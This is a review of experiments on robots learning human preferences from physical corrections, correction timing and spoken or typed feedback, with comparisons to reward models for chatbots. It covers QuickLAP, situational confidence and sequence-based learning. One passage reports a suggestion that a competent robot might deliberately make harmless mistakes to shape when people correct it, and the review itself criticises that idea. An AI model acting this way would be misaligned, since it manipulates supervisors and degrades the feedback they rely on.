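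The study's 120 trials came from only ten people, all aged 18 to 34 with technical backgrounds. Trials by the same person tend to be similar, so they provide less evidence than trials by 120 different people would. The large differences in force and time remain credible for people like these, but the study doesn't show how an older person, or someone with limited use of their arms, would get on with the same robot.

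Another problem is that the participants weren't teaching the robot their own preferences. Bajcsy and colleagues chose what the robot should do and showed each participant the original path and the desired one before the task. They did this because people want different things and the experimenters couldn't observe those preferences directly. Without assigning one, they couldn't have calculated how close the robot came to it.

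Because the preferences are assigned, the study measures how well people can convey a goal they have just seen. Someone with a robot at home may have no complete path in mind and may realize they want the arm farther away only once it comes too close. They may care about something for which the robot has no feature, which can't happen when experimenters build the goal from the robot's own features. The robot may also annoy them slightly, but not enough for them to push it. Results with assigned preferences therefore probably overstate how well the same method would learn people's own preferences.

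Researchers still rely on this design. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), which tests corrections given in words instead of pushes, showed participants the robot's current path next to a goal path that was optimal for the experimenters' chosen reward. The problem of assigned preferences therefore remains. Participants watched the robot in simulation because some of the methods being compared made the arm move erratically.

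### Several pushes with one purpose

The update rule treats each push as separate evidence, which fails when a person needs several pushes to get what they want. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021), two robot arms carried a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. Participants had to redirect the bag without squeezing or stretching it, but they could push only one arm at a time. The first push therefore deformed the bag a little, and the second restored its shape. A robot that interprets the first push by itself infers that the person doesn't mind the bag being deformed.

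Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence of $K$ corrections:

$$D = \sum_{t=1}^{K} \delta^{K-t} R(\xi_H^t, \theta) - \gamma \sum_{t=1}^{K} \lVert a_H^t \rVert^2$$

Here $R(\xi_H^t, \theta)$ is the reward of the path after correction $t$, and $a_H^t$ is the correction. The number $\delta$ controls how much the earlier paths count, and $\gamma$ sets the penalty for effort. For each candidate set of weights, the robot compares this score with the best score that the same number of corrections could have achieved. If the person could have scored much higher under those weights, the weights are probably wrong. Finding the best sequence of corrections is slow, so the robot calculates it for a sample of weights before the task begins.

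Nine participants each corrected the arms in five episodes, and the robot had to identify the assigned reward from three candidates. It was right in 82% of episodes when it used the sequence of pushes, 53% when it used only the final path, and 31% when it treated each push independently. Guessing would be right about 33% of the time, so treating pushes independently worked no better than chance.

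This is stronger evidence than a comparison with impedance control because all three methods learned from the same corrections. The advantage depends on the task, though. Li and colleagues also had 15 people steer simulated robots with arrow keys, without physical contact. The final path was about as informative as the sequence when there was one robot, but much less informative when two robots had to stay in formation.

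### Learning without a list of features

Bajcsy's robot and Li's both start with a list of the features that might matter. Mehta and Losey (2022) remove that requirement in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. They train three small neural networks to score the robot's states directly and average the results. The networks can learn from full demonstrations, in which the person guides the arm through the whole task, from corrections to part of a motion, and from rankings of motions the person has watched. For demonstrations and corrections, the computer generates slightly altered versions of what the person did, and the networks learn to score the person's version higher.

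Fifteen participants each taught a seven-joint arm one of three tasks, with five people per task: carrying a cup close to the table, keeping away from the person, or scooping and pouring. Every participant used four learning methods and gave six pieces of feedback for each. For the combined method, these were two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings. Regret differed significantly between methods (F(3,12) = 6.94, p < 0.05), and the combined method had the lowest average regret on every task. On two of the tasks, though, it was not significantly better than behaviour cloning, which copies the person's demonstrations directly.

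The study can't show how much the pushes contributed, because the combined method differed from the other methods in its learning algorithm as well as in its mix of feedback. Participants didn't find it significantly easier to teach. They preferred it to two of the alternatives, but those took more than 15 minutes to train and run, compared with about 10 for the combined method.

Mehta and Losey's simulations are more informative on this point because they used the same algorithm with different kinds of feedback. Six corrections led to less regret than six demonstrations or six rankings, and a mixture of all three did best. The researchers attribute the advantage over demonstrations to timing, since the simulated person gave all the demonstrations at once but made each correction after the robot had updated. If so, a person who typed comments after watching each new attempt might get at least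 part of the same benefit.

In further simulations, feature-based methods given every relevant feature did as well as or better than the neural networks, which use no feature list. When one feature was missing, the networks beat the update rule of Losey and colleagues on two of three tasks, with no significant difference on the third. One feature-based method got worse as it received more rankings from 500 simulated people, because it fit them using only the two features it had.

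Mehta and Losey also suggest a use for combining physical and non-physical feedback. Someone who can't reach the far side of a table will give demonstrations that all stop short of it. Because this bias is consistent, more demonstrations won't correct it, but the same person can watch two complete motions and say which is better. The researchers propose that a robot could learn which kinds of feedback are biased for a particular user, though they haven't yet tested this.

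### The moment a person steps in

The update rule uses where a person pushes the robot but not when they decided to push. Suppose an arm carrying a block heads towards a red hole and then turns towards a blue one. Someone who wants the block in the red hole has little reason to push the arm before it turns, so an earlier push suggests that the person wants the block somewhere else.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested this idea on recordings of 120 people supervising a seven-joint arm as it put shapes into matching coloured holes. The recordings cover 7,435 episodes and 3,585 physical corrections. The researchers trained a model to predict when a person would intervene if a given hole were the goal. They then applied Bayes' rule to its predictions to infer the goal from the time of the push, and combined the result with the position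 and initial direction of the push.

Adding the timing improved what the robot could infer from the start of a correction, but only when the researchers left out corrections made in the last tenth of the motion. When they included those, the combined model did worse than position and direction alone. This restriction matters because people usually waited until the last tenth to correct the robot. A later analysis of the same recordings found only 876 corrections before that point, about a quarter of the total. Once the robot knew where the person had let go of the gripper, timing added nothing at any stage, since people usually let go very close to the goal. In practice, timing could let a robot start helping before the person finishes an early correction.

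The recordings also allow a rare test of the Boltzmann-rational model on real pushes. A common version of the model predicts that people are more likely to intervene when the robot's motion is less efficient. Wang and colleagues found that a model with six further features, such as whether the robot was moving straight towards the goal, predicted interventions better than efficiency alone. Their earlier work with the same participants found that people step in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seems more competent. A robot that treated every early push as a strong objection would therefore infer some of these people's preferences incorrectly.

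Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turn the same kind of data into pairwise comparisons, the format used to train language models. They treat the corrected motion after an intervention as better than the motion the robot had planned. They also treat each moment leading up to the intervention as worse than the previous one, on the theory that people step in after watching things get worse. They then train a neural network to give the better member of each pair a higher value.

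Wang and Fitzgerald used the 876 earlier corrections to measure how far the inferred goals diverged from the true one, with zero meaning a perfect match. The divergence was 0.703 when they compared the corrected and planned motions as wholes, and 0.073 when they compared them at 30 points along the way. A single push can therefore supply much more usable evidence if the robot learns from how the motion changed from moment to moment, although the 30 comparisons are not independent because they all come from one human decision.

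The comparisons from before the intervention were better for predicting when a person would step in, with an average error of 0.938 seconds, against 1.182 seconds for the point-by-point comparisons. Using both kinds together did well on both tests but was not significantly better than the best single kind on either. The results also held for people whose corrections were not in the network's training data.

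Both timing studies analysed the recordings afterwards, and the robot never learned from participants, although they believed it did. It followed a preset path and replanned only after a correction ended. People might time their pushes differently with a robot that visibly improves, as they come to expect it to fix its own mistakes. The experimenters also assigned the goals, and Wang and Fitzgerald's method requires the correct goal for each training example to learn what a correction means. A researcher can supply that goal for a block and a coloured hole, but much less easily for how close someone likes a robot arm to come to their face.

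## Experiments on misread corrections

People who push a robot arm often change more than they meant to, especially when the arm has many joints. A push meant to lower a mug can also tilt it, and the robot can easily learn from the tilt as if it were intended. Typing "lower" doesn't introduce an accidental tilt.

### Pushes with side effects

Losey and colleagues compared two ways of handling the problem. Their standard update rule, called all-at-once, changes every weight in proportion to the change in its feature. The one-at-a-time rule changes only the weight of the feature that changed most. The earlier push changed nearness by +1 and uprightness by −0.5. With a learning rate of 1, the all-at-once rule changes their weights by +1 and −0.5, while the one-at-a-time rule changes only the nearness weight, by +1.

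The second rule assumes that people try to fix one thing at a time. Ideally, the robot would calculate how changing each weight alone would alter its planned path, then pick the weight whose effect best matched the push. That takes too long during a movement, so Losey and colleagues assume that changing a weight mainly affects its own feature. The robot chooses again at each moment of contact, so a person can lower the mug first and straighten it afterwards.

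The one-at-a-time rule fails when the side effect is larger than the intended change. If a push lowered the mug but tilted it more, say (+0.4, −0.5), the rule would reduce this to (0, −0.5), discarding the correction and keeping the mistake. Which feature the rule keeps also depends on how the designer scales them, because height and tilt have no natural common unit.

When the simulated person's corrections were perfect, the two rules did equally well. Losey and colleagues then simulated a clumsier person, who wanted the coffee carried closer to the table but also tended to pull it towards their own body. On average, this person corrected the all-at-once robot at 5.24 moments during the task and the one-at-a-time robot at 3.56. The all-at-once robot had started to learn that closeness to the person mattered, and the person had to undo that.

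Next, 12 people from the University of California, Berkeley, pushed a real seven-jointed arm by hand as it carried a cup to a table. The robot's features were the length of its path, the cup's distance from the table and the cup's angle, each with its own weight. In one task, the robot carried the cup too high, and only the weight for height was wrong. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle, so participants had to correct two weights. As in the earlier study, the researchers assigned the goal.

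The results for the one-at-a-time rule, compared with all-at-once, depended on the task.

| Measure | Only height was wrong | Height and angle were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |
| Alignment of the final weights with the true ones | No significant difference | Better |
| Cup angle on the path the robot finally learned | Closer to ideal | Closer to ideal |
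| Cup height on the path the robot finally learned | Further from ideal | Closer to ideal |

When only the height was wrong, the one-at-a-time rule protected the angle, which was already correct, but the robot learned the height less accurately (p < 0.001). Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule is more useful when the teaching task is more complex. The height may also have suffered because, as in the calculation above, the robot learned nothing about it whenever a push changed the angle more than the height.

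Participants rated the one-at-a-time robot as better at updating what they meant to change and less likely to need a correction undone. But they didn't push with significantly less force or for significantly less time, and they didn't feel significantly more successful. The quality of the robot's motion during the task didn't differ overall either. The gain was in what the robot had learned by the end, and it was clear only when both weights needed correcting.

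The researchers also told participants which rule the robot was using and how it worked, to limit how much they would have to learn during the task. But a participant who knew that the robot would pick a single feature could have aimed each push accordingly. The results therefore describe people who understand how the robot will interpret their pushes, and a new user at home might not.

Text comparisons can also cause unintended learning, as when a reward model learns to favour longer answers. The developer can see both answers in advance and balance their lengths across the dataset, but nobody can choose the side effects of a push beforehand. However, the person at the robot can see the cup start to tilt and push it back, while someone who rates answers usually never sees what the reward model learned from the rating.

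### Preferences the robot has no feature for

Updating one weight at a time helps only if the robot has a feature for what the person is correcting. Suppose someone pushes a mug sideways to keep hot coffee away from their body, but the robot has no feature for distance from the person. If the mug also sinks a little, its height may be the only known feature that changed. In that case, the robot will wrongly infer under either rule that the person wants the mug lower.

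*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to detect this misspecification. Most methods identify which of the robot's hypotheses best explains a push, but this one also estimates whether any of them explains it well.

The method uses $\beta$, the number in the Boltzmann-rational model that says how reliably a person picks the better option. Designers normally fix $\beta$ in advance. Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer it together with the weights $\theta$, by keeping a probability for every combination of the two:

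$$b'(\theta, \beta) \propto P(u_H \mid \theta, \beta)\, b(\theta, \beta)$$

Here $b$ and $b'$ are the probabilities before and after the push $u_H$, with the same rescaling as before. Bobu and colleagues call $\beta$ the robot's situational confidence. If only low values of $\beta$ fit the push, whatever the weights, then the person looks almost random to the robot. The likelier explanation is that the person wants something the robot can't represent. (The weights all have the same overall length, since doubling every weight and halving $\beta$ would give identical predictions.)

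A small calculation shows why low confidence should slow learning. Suppose a person can raise the mug fully, leave it where it is, lower it slightly or lower it fully. These actions change its nearness to the table by −1, 0, +0.3 and +1, respectively. The robot considers two equally likely weights for nearness, +1 and −1. One version of the robot fixes $\beta$ at 3, and the other starts by treating 0 and 3 as equally likely values of $\beta$.

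| What the push does | Probability of "wants it near the table", $\beta$ fixed at 3 | Same probability, $\beta$ inferred | Probability that $\beta$ is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the mug slightly | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Lowers the mug fully | 0.997 | 0.81 | 0.37 |

Lowering the mug slightly is an odd choice for someone who wants it near the table, because they could have lowered it fully. The first robot has no other way to explain the push, so it still becomes fairly sure that the person wants the mug near the table. The second can attribute the push to $\beta = 0$, which would make the push uninformative, so its estimate barely moves from 0.5. But the second robot also learns more slowly from clear pushes, although a second full push would raise its estimate from 0.81 to 0.93.

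Keeping all these probabilities takes too long while the arm is moving, so for corrections Bobu and colleagues estimate $\beta$ from how efficient the push was:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u_H \rVert^2 - \lVert u_H^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

The term $u_H^*$ is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, $k$ is the number of dimensions the force can act in, and $\lambda$ is the penalty on effort. Pushing straight down is an efficient way to lower a mug, so it gives a high $\hat\beta$. Pushing mostly sideways and lowering the mug a little gives a low $\hat\beta$, because most of the force didn't change any feature the robot knows.

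The robot converts $\hat\beta$ into $p$, the probability that its features explain the push, using recorded pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. It then scales the usual update by that probability:

$$\hat\theta^{t+1} = \hat\theta^{t} + \alpha\, p\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H^t) - \Phi(\xi_R^t)\big)$$

If $p$ is 1, this is the all-at-once rule. If $p$ is 0, the robot learns nothing from the push.

### Tests of situational confidence

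Bobu and colleagues first tested the idea on full demonstrations. Twelve people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup from a cupboard shelf to a table, passing a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When participants tried to avoid the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, confidence was low and no set of weights was clearly more likely than the others.

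The method failed when the person was in a different position. Some movements that kept the cup away from the person's body now also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop. That error could stay hidden as long as neither the person nor the laptop moved. If someone moved the laptop, the robot might carry the coffee right past the person.

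Having the right feature wasn't always enough either, because people and the designer could mean different things by "close to the table". The robot measured closeness by adding up the cup's height above the table at every point on the path, so the best path lowered the cup immediately and then slid it along just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, which looks more natural but scored as a mistake. A single demonstration therefore left the robot's estimate of the weights uncertain, although all twelve together pointed to the right ones.

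The researchers recorded single corrective pushes from 12 more people on a robot arm that didn't learn, then calculated what the robot would have inferred with different features removed from its model. The estimated $\hat\beta$ was significantly higher when the model included the feature the person was trying to correct. Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot using the ordinary rule would have learned something false from them.

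A final study tested the method while the robot learned from another 12 people, who pushed its arm by hand to correct a cup that was too high or at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, the robot lacked the relevant feature. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated its confidence had significantly lower regret than one with a fixed $\beta$ (p = 0.001), and its weights shifted less. When the feature was present, the two did about equally well (p = 0.9991 for regret). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method.

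Participants did not rate the new method as significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This fits the method's purpose, which is to stop the robot from learning a false preference, not to supply the missing one. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with low confidence could ask the person for clarification or, in assistive settings, ignore the correction and continue. Asking seems safer for a robot that works close to someone's body, since the pushes it can't explain may reflect preferences its designer forgot.

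The method also can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of the person. Someone who can't push straight down might lower a mug very inefficiently, and the robot would then discount the correction even though it had the right feature to learn from it.

### Why a richer model can hide the error

Bobu and colleagues point out that trying to fix misspecification by giving the robot more features, or a neural network that can represent almost any preference, makes it harder to detect. In a rich enough set of hypotheses, some hypothesis will nearly fit any single push, and the robot will attribute the remaining mismatch to slight noise in the person's movement. The robot needs many pushes in varied situations to detect that no single hypothesis fits them all. Their experiments used only a few features, so they don't show how well the method would work in a richer model.

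Extra features can also directly harm performance. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* tested robots that received a series of corrections in words. Its method, FLEX, kept performing well after it had learned the user's reward, but every method it was compared with got worse as irrelevant features built up. A correction in words therefore doesn't guarantee that the robot will add the right feature and no others.

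Bobu and colleagues stress that any model can fail to capture the reason behind a person's action, so text-only preference learning faces the same basic problem. A patient might prefer one of two chatbot answers because it agrees with what their doctor said that morning. The doctor's advice isn't in the text. As with the laptop error, the reward model has to attribute the choice to something it can represent, such as a reassuring tone.

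In this situation, the direction and force of a push can give the robot a warning sign, because it can check whether there was an easier way to get the same result. A click on the better answer takes the same effort whatever the reason behind it, so a learner would need many clicks to notice that they fit no consistent set of scores. A written explanation could work better than either, if the system asks for one and can use it.

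### How the robot's behaviour changes the corrections

So far, the errors have come from what the robot makes of a push. Its behaviour also affects whether people push at all. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, ran the shape-placing experiment that supplied the recordings for the two timing studies. Each of the 60 participants watched 64 attempts and could take hold of the arm at any time. (The later timing analysis by Wang and colleagues gives the number of participants as 120.)

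The researchers varied how competent the robot was and how it moved. The competent robot was on course to succeed in 75% of attempts and the incompetent one in 25%. The motion was predictable (short and efficient), legible (exaggerated so that an observer could tell early where the robot was heading) or illegible (first moving towards holes the robot wasn't aiming for). Ten people saw each of the six combinations.

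The researchers expected people to trust the competent robot too much and miss its mistakes. The opposite happened.

| Error by the person | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Did not correct an attempt that was going to fail | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Corrected an attempt that was going to succeed | 9.8% | 2.0% |

Both differences were statistically significant. Legibility had no significant effect on either error, though groups of ten may be too small to show an effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail.

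Workload might also have played a part, since the incompetent robot needed correcting in 48 of the 64 attempts and the competent one in only 16. But people missed fewer failures in the second half of the session than in the first, which suggests that tiredness wasn't the main cause, although practice could have masked some fatigue. The difference between the two robots persisted when the researchers left out the first 32 attempts, so people getting used to the robot doesn't fully explain it.

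These errors matter because a missed correction teaches a robot that treats silence as approval that a failure was acceptable. Wang and colleagues note that an unnecessary correction does less damage, because the person still moves the shape to a correct place. They also suggest that a competent robot might occasionally make harmless mistakes on purpose to discourage unnecessary corrections. That would be a bad idea for a feeding robot, because people missed more of the failures when the robot failed more often.

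People also stepped in earlier when the robot was competent. With predictable motion, they did so with about 14% of the competent robot's path remaining, compared with about 5% of the incompetent robot's. The figures for legible motion were similar. This evidence is weaker than the error rates because the analysis treated every correction as independent, even though each person gave many.

A person who steps in that late may have little choice about what to do. Wang and Fitzgerald point out that a correction may show only an acceptable recovery from the robot's mistake, not the behaviour the person would have preferred from the start. Someone who grabs a robot's arm just before it spills coffee shows that they prefer the resulting movement to a spill. If the robot treated the whole movement as an ideal demonstration, it would learn to approach the table badly and swerve at the end.

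The way a robot moves also influences when people intervene. Wang and colleagues removed one feature at a time from their model of when people intervene. For the minority of corrections that came before the last tenth of the motion, removing the feature for whether the arm was heading straight towards the goal made predictions worse, but removing the feature for distance to the goal improved them. The researchers infer that people pay more attention to how a robot is moving than to how far it still has to go. People could therefore correct two robots heading for the same mistake at different moments.

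In the 2025 study, Wang and colleagues found that people who put more effort into a correction tended to place the shape more precisely, but the relationship was weak. For the incompetent robot, this relationship was significantly weaker when the motion was legible than when it was predictable. A learning rule that gave more weight to harder pushes would therefore rely on a signal whose meaning changes with the robot's behaviour.

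Pairwise comparisons of text avoid part of this problem. The rater has to choose between two answers, so nobody has to interpret silence, and a rater who has become stricter will usually be stricter about both. In ordinary conversation with a chatbot, however, users decide for themselves whether an answer is bad enough to complain about. If they react as the robot's supervisors did, they may let a poor chatbot's errors pass and object to a good one's correct answers.

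## Experiments that compare corrections, words and both

If someone lowers a mug, tilts it by accident and says "closer to the table", a robot that interprets the sentence correctly can ignore the tilt. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, gave this idea its most direct test so far. They built a system that learns from a correction and a spoken sentence together, then compared it with versions that leave one of the two out of the calculation. (The researchers work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and presented the system at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in 2026.)

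### How QuickLAP combines a correction and a sentence

QuickLAP starts from Bajcsy and colleagues' update rule, which changes each weight in proportion to the change in its feature. When a person corrects the robot and speaks, the system also calls a language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) twice. Each call includes the person's sentence, a description of each feature, and how much the correction changed that feature.

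One call produces an attention mask, which is 1 for each feature the sentence is about and 0 for the rest. For "closer to the table", the mask should be 1 for nearness and 0 for uprightness. The other call produces two numbers for each feature. The language shift $\mu_i$ estimates how much the feature's weight should change, and the confidence $m_i$, between 0 and 1, indicates how clearly the sentence supports that change.

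The mask $r_i$ sets the prior precision, which controls how firmly the robot holds on to its current weight:

$$\Lambda_i = \frac{1}{\alpha\,(r_i + \epsilon)}$$

In the experiments $\alpha$ was 1 and $\epsilon$ was one millionth. The precision is therefore about 1 for a feature in the mask and a million for any other feature. The confidence sets the language variance, which is small when the sentence is clear and large when it is vague:

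$$\sigma_i^2 = k^2 \left(\frac{1 - m_i}{m_i + \epsilon'}\right)^2$$

Here $k$ is a scale chosen by the designer, and $\epsilon'$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The combined update is

$$\hat\theta_i^{t+1} = \hat\theta_i^{t} + \frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i + \mu_i}{\Lambda_i\,\sigma_i^2 + 1}$$

where $\Delta\Phi_i$ is the change that the correction made to feature $i$.

Suppose the feature changed by 0.5, the language shift is 1.5, and the prior precision and language variance are both 1. The weight then rises by (0.5 + 1.5)/(1 + 1), or 1.0. The correction alone would have raised it by 0.5, and the language model proposed 1.5, so the update lands halfway between them. The rule always takes a weighted average of this kind, and the confidence decides which side counts for more. With $k = 1$, the same correction and the same shift give these results:

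| Confidence | Language variance | Change in the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.012 | 1.49 |

If the mask is 0, the precision of a million dominates the bottom line, and the weight moves by only about 0.000002.

The one-at-a-time rule fails when a push tilts the mug more than it lowers it. QuickLAP selects the feature based on what the person said, so in that case it would keep the change in nearness, provided the language model interprets the sentence correctly.

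The rule has two weaknesses. It treats the language shift as separate evidence, although the language model received the effects of the correction as input when it produced that shift. A clumsy push can therefore influence the result twice. The system also caps each language shift at five times the change in the feature. If a correction leaves a feature unchanged, the cap is zero, and the robot learns nothing about that feature even if the person mentions it.

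Abi Nader and colleagues also assume that the language shifts are right on average and that the confidence scores reflect real uncertainty. They used an off-the-shelf language model without calibrating it and list calibration as an open problem.

### Errors in simulation

In the first experiments, a program with known weights simulated the person. The researchers normalised the learned and true weights so that only their relative sizes mattered, then averaged the squared differences, with zero being a perfect match.

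In one task, a simulated arm carried an object past a block. Moving the arm away from the block usually also took the object further from its goal, so the correction alone was ambiguous. The error was 0.102 for corrections alone, 0.043 for a version called "language only", and 0.044 for the full system. A version that used the mask to choose features but took the size of each change from the correction had an error of 0.100, so in this task, knowing which features mattered barely reduced the error without an estimate of how much they mattered.

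The driving tests used four road scenes. When the car came too close to a traffic cone, the simulated driver corrected it, up to four times per drive, and used one of six phrases ranging from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone".

| Scene | Correction alone | Correction and mask | Full system | Reduction from correction alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, a cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 | 70% |
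| Two lanes, a cone and a puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 | 87% |
| Three lanes, a cone, a puddle and a car | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 | 23% |
| Four lanes, several cones, puddles and cars | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 | 35% |

The full system did best in every scene, but Abi Nader and colleagues overstate the margin when they report that it reduced error by over 70% compared with both corrections alone and simpler ways of adding language. Compared with corrections alone, the reduction reaches 70% in only two of the four driving scenes. The reduction in average error is 59% across all four scenes and 56% in the arm task. Compared with the version that has only the mask, the reduction passes 70% in only one scene.

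For the scene with a cone and a puddle, the paper also gives a standard error of 0.109 for an average error of 0.076. These errors are never negative, so their standard error can't be larger than their average. One of the two numbers must be wrong or mislabelled.

The gains were smallest in the scenes with other cars, probably because all six phrases were about the cone, while the simulated driver's preferences in those scenes gave the most weight to cars (50, compared with 40 for cones). Words can clarify the preference a person mentions, but the robot still has to work out the others.

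Even a vague phrase reduced the error. Averaged over the four scenes, the error was 0.514 for corrections alone, 0.277 when "Be careful" was added to the corrections, and 0.167 when "Steer clear of the cone" was added instead. "Be careful" doesn't name an object, so much of that improvement probably came from the language model applying its general knowledge of driving to the feature changes it received. That knowledge helps when the user wants what most drivers want, but it could mislead the robot when the user has an unusual preference.

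### What "language only" left out

In the simulations, the full system was no better than "language only". In the four-lane scene, for example, their errors were 0.206 and 0.202 respectively. This doesn't show that the correction was unnecessary once the person had spoken, because the language model in "language only" still received the change that the correction had made to every feature. Only the final formula left the correction out. When "Be careful" comes with a list showing that the distance to the cone went up, the list gives a strong hint about what the person meant.

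Abi Nader and colleagues also tested a version in which the language model received the sentence without the feature changes or the current weights. Its errors were higher in both the arm and driving tasks, especially for vague phrases. Both versions used the same sentence, so the comparison measures the effect of context and does not compare words with physical corrections. It shows that much of a correction's value can come from helping the model interpret the sentence that goes with it.

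The researchers left out a condition in which people speak without correcting the robot, because QuickLAP interprets sentences that explain a correction. Their experiments therefore don't show how well a robot would learn from speech alone.

### Tests with people

Twelve expert users first tried the system with a simulated robot arm. They moved the arm with a 3D mouse (a knob that can be pushed and twisted in every direction) and explained their corrections aloud. As in the earlier laboratory studies, the researchers told participants which behaviour to teach. Both versions that used language had lower error than corrections alone and, as in the simulations, performed about equally well.

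Processing each correction took roughly three to six seconds: about one second to record the speech, one to two seconds to transcribe it, and 0.4 to 1.5 seconds for each of the two calls to the language model. That is a long delay compared with the 15-second motions in the experiment by Bajcsy and colleagues. Abi Nader and colleagues expect smaller models and faster transcription to reduce it to less than a second.

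The main study involved 15 people without special expertise, who supervised a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals. Each of them taught the car three times, with a different scene and a different learning method each time, and in every condition they both steered and spoke. Abi Nader and colleagues report these averages:

| Measure | Correction alone | Language only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
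| Error of the learned driving | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Overall rank (3 is best) | 1.67 | 1.80 | 2.53 |
| Understandability | 2.03 | 3.40 | 3.83 |
| Collaboration | 2.40 | 3.23 | 3.50 |
| Ease of use | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.53 |
| Predictability | 2.30 | 2.37 | 2.80 |

Using both signals gave significantly lower error than corrections alone (p = 0.040) or language alone (p = 0.015), and participants ranked it significantly higher than either. They also found it more understandable and collaborative than corrections alone. The differences in ease of use and predictability were not significant. The result for ease of use is unsurprising because participants had to steer and speak with every method.

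Combining the signals cut the error by 21% compared with corrections alone, while the cut with simulated drivers in the same three scenes was about 54%. The "language only" version lost nearly all of its advantage.

Abi Nader and colleagues attribute this to the way people talk. The simulated phrases each pointed to a single feature, but participants said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any one feature the car had. The system should then have less confidence in the sentence and rely more on the steering. One participant said "stay away" while mistakenly steering towards the obstacle, and the sentence kept the robot from learning the wrong preference. Another pronounced "cone" as "coin", and the language model interpreted the word correctly because the scene contained a cone and no coins. These are single incidents, and the researchers note that they haven't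 measured how well the system handles contradictory signals in general.

Because everyone gave the same kinds of feedback in every condition, the differences come from which feedback the learner used. The study doesn't show what people would do if they had only one way to communicate. They might steer more carefully if they knew the car couldn't process speech, or choose more precise words if they couldn't steer.

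No participant touched a robot in either study. A steering wheel moves in few ways, and most adults have practised using one. Pushing a seven-jointed arm by hand produces different side effects, such as the tilted cup, and neither study tested whether a sentence would remove them. The results are good evidence that words help a learner interpret control inputs, but weaker evidence that they help it interpret physical contact.

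### A sentence compared with a choice

QuickLAP adds words to a correction. Yang, Jun and colleagues at the University of Southern California tested words against pairwise comparisons, the usual signal in RLHF, in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024). Their participants watched a robot perform a task and either picked the better of two motions or typed a comment on one, such as "move faster".

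A choice between two motions carries at most one bit of information. A comment can carry more because the person has more options. In this experiment the comments covered three aspects of the motion (speed, distance from a pan, and skill at picking up a spoon), and each could go up or down. That makes six possible messages, so a comment could carry up to about 2.6 bits.

To use the comments, the robot needs a grounding for them. The researchers trained one neural network to turn each motion into a list of numbers, $\phi$, and another to turn each sentence $l$ into a list of the same length, $\psi_l$. The training examples were pairs of motions, A and B, with a sentence describing how B differed from A. Training pushed up the value of

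$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\psi_l \cdot (\phi_B - \phi_A)}}$$

which is close to 1 when the sentence points in the direction from A to B. Adding a sentence to a motion then gives an imagined motion, $\phi + \psi_l$, which is the original one changed as the person asked. The robot treats the comment as a comparison in which the imagined motion beats the original, and applies the Bradley–Terry formula.

The robot also learns from what the person didn't mention. Someone who asks it to keep further from the pan could have asked for more speed instead, so the robot treats the requested improvement as better than those that other sentences would have produced. In simulation, the robot did worse without this reasoning about alternatives, which Jeon and colleagues set out in theory.

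The grounding is imperfect. On new motions and sentences, the sentence pointed in the right direction in about 85% of cases in one simulated environment and about 83% in the other. The grounding also had to be trained for the setting, and for the real robot the researchers collected 321 motions and 496 sentences from a single toy kitchen.

Ten people then taught a real arm to take a spoon from the wall without passing over a pan. They gave 20 comments and made 20 choices, with half the group starting with comments and half with choices. After every five answers, the robot performed the motion it currently scored highest, and participants rated that motion from 1 to 5. Participants had to teach the robot to avoid the pan but could decide for themselves how fast it should move. The study therefore comes closer to measuring people's own preferences than an experiment that assigns the whole goal,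 although there is no true set of weights to check the answers against.

Ratings over the course of the session were significantly higher with comments than with choices (p < 0.05). Participants also took 11.3% less time per answer on average, even though they had to type, because they watched one motion instead of two and didn't have to decide between motions that looked alike. Their scores in a questionnaire about the robot's learning were 23.9% higher on average. They were also asked which aspects of each method they found satisfactory:

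| Aspect | Comments | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Saves time | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Adapts to me | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Most people still found it more convenient to pick one of two motions, and this may be even more so for users who find typing or speaking tiring.

Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a longer account in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*. The same ten people had first improved a motion through comments alone in another study, and this practice may have biased the comparison. The sample was also small, and ratings for the comment method dipped between the fifth and tenth answers. Hirota and colleagues suggest that participants may have been more lenient early on.

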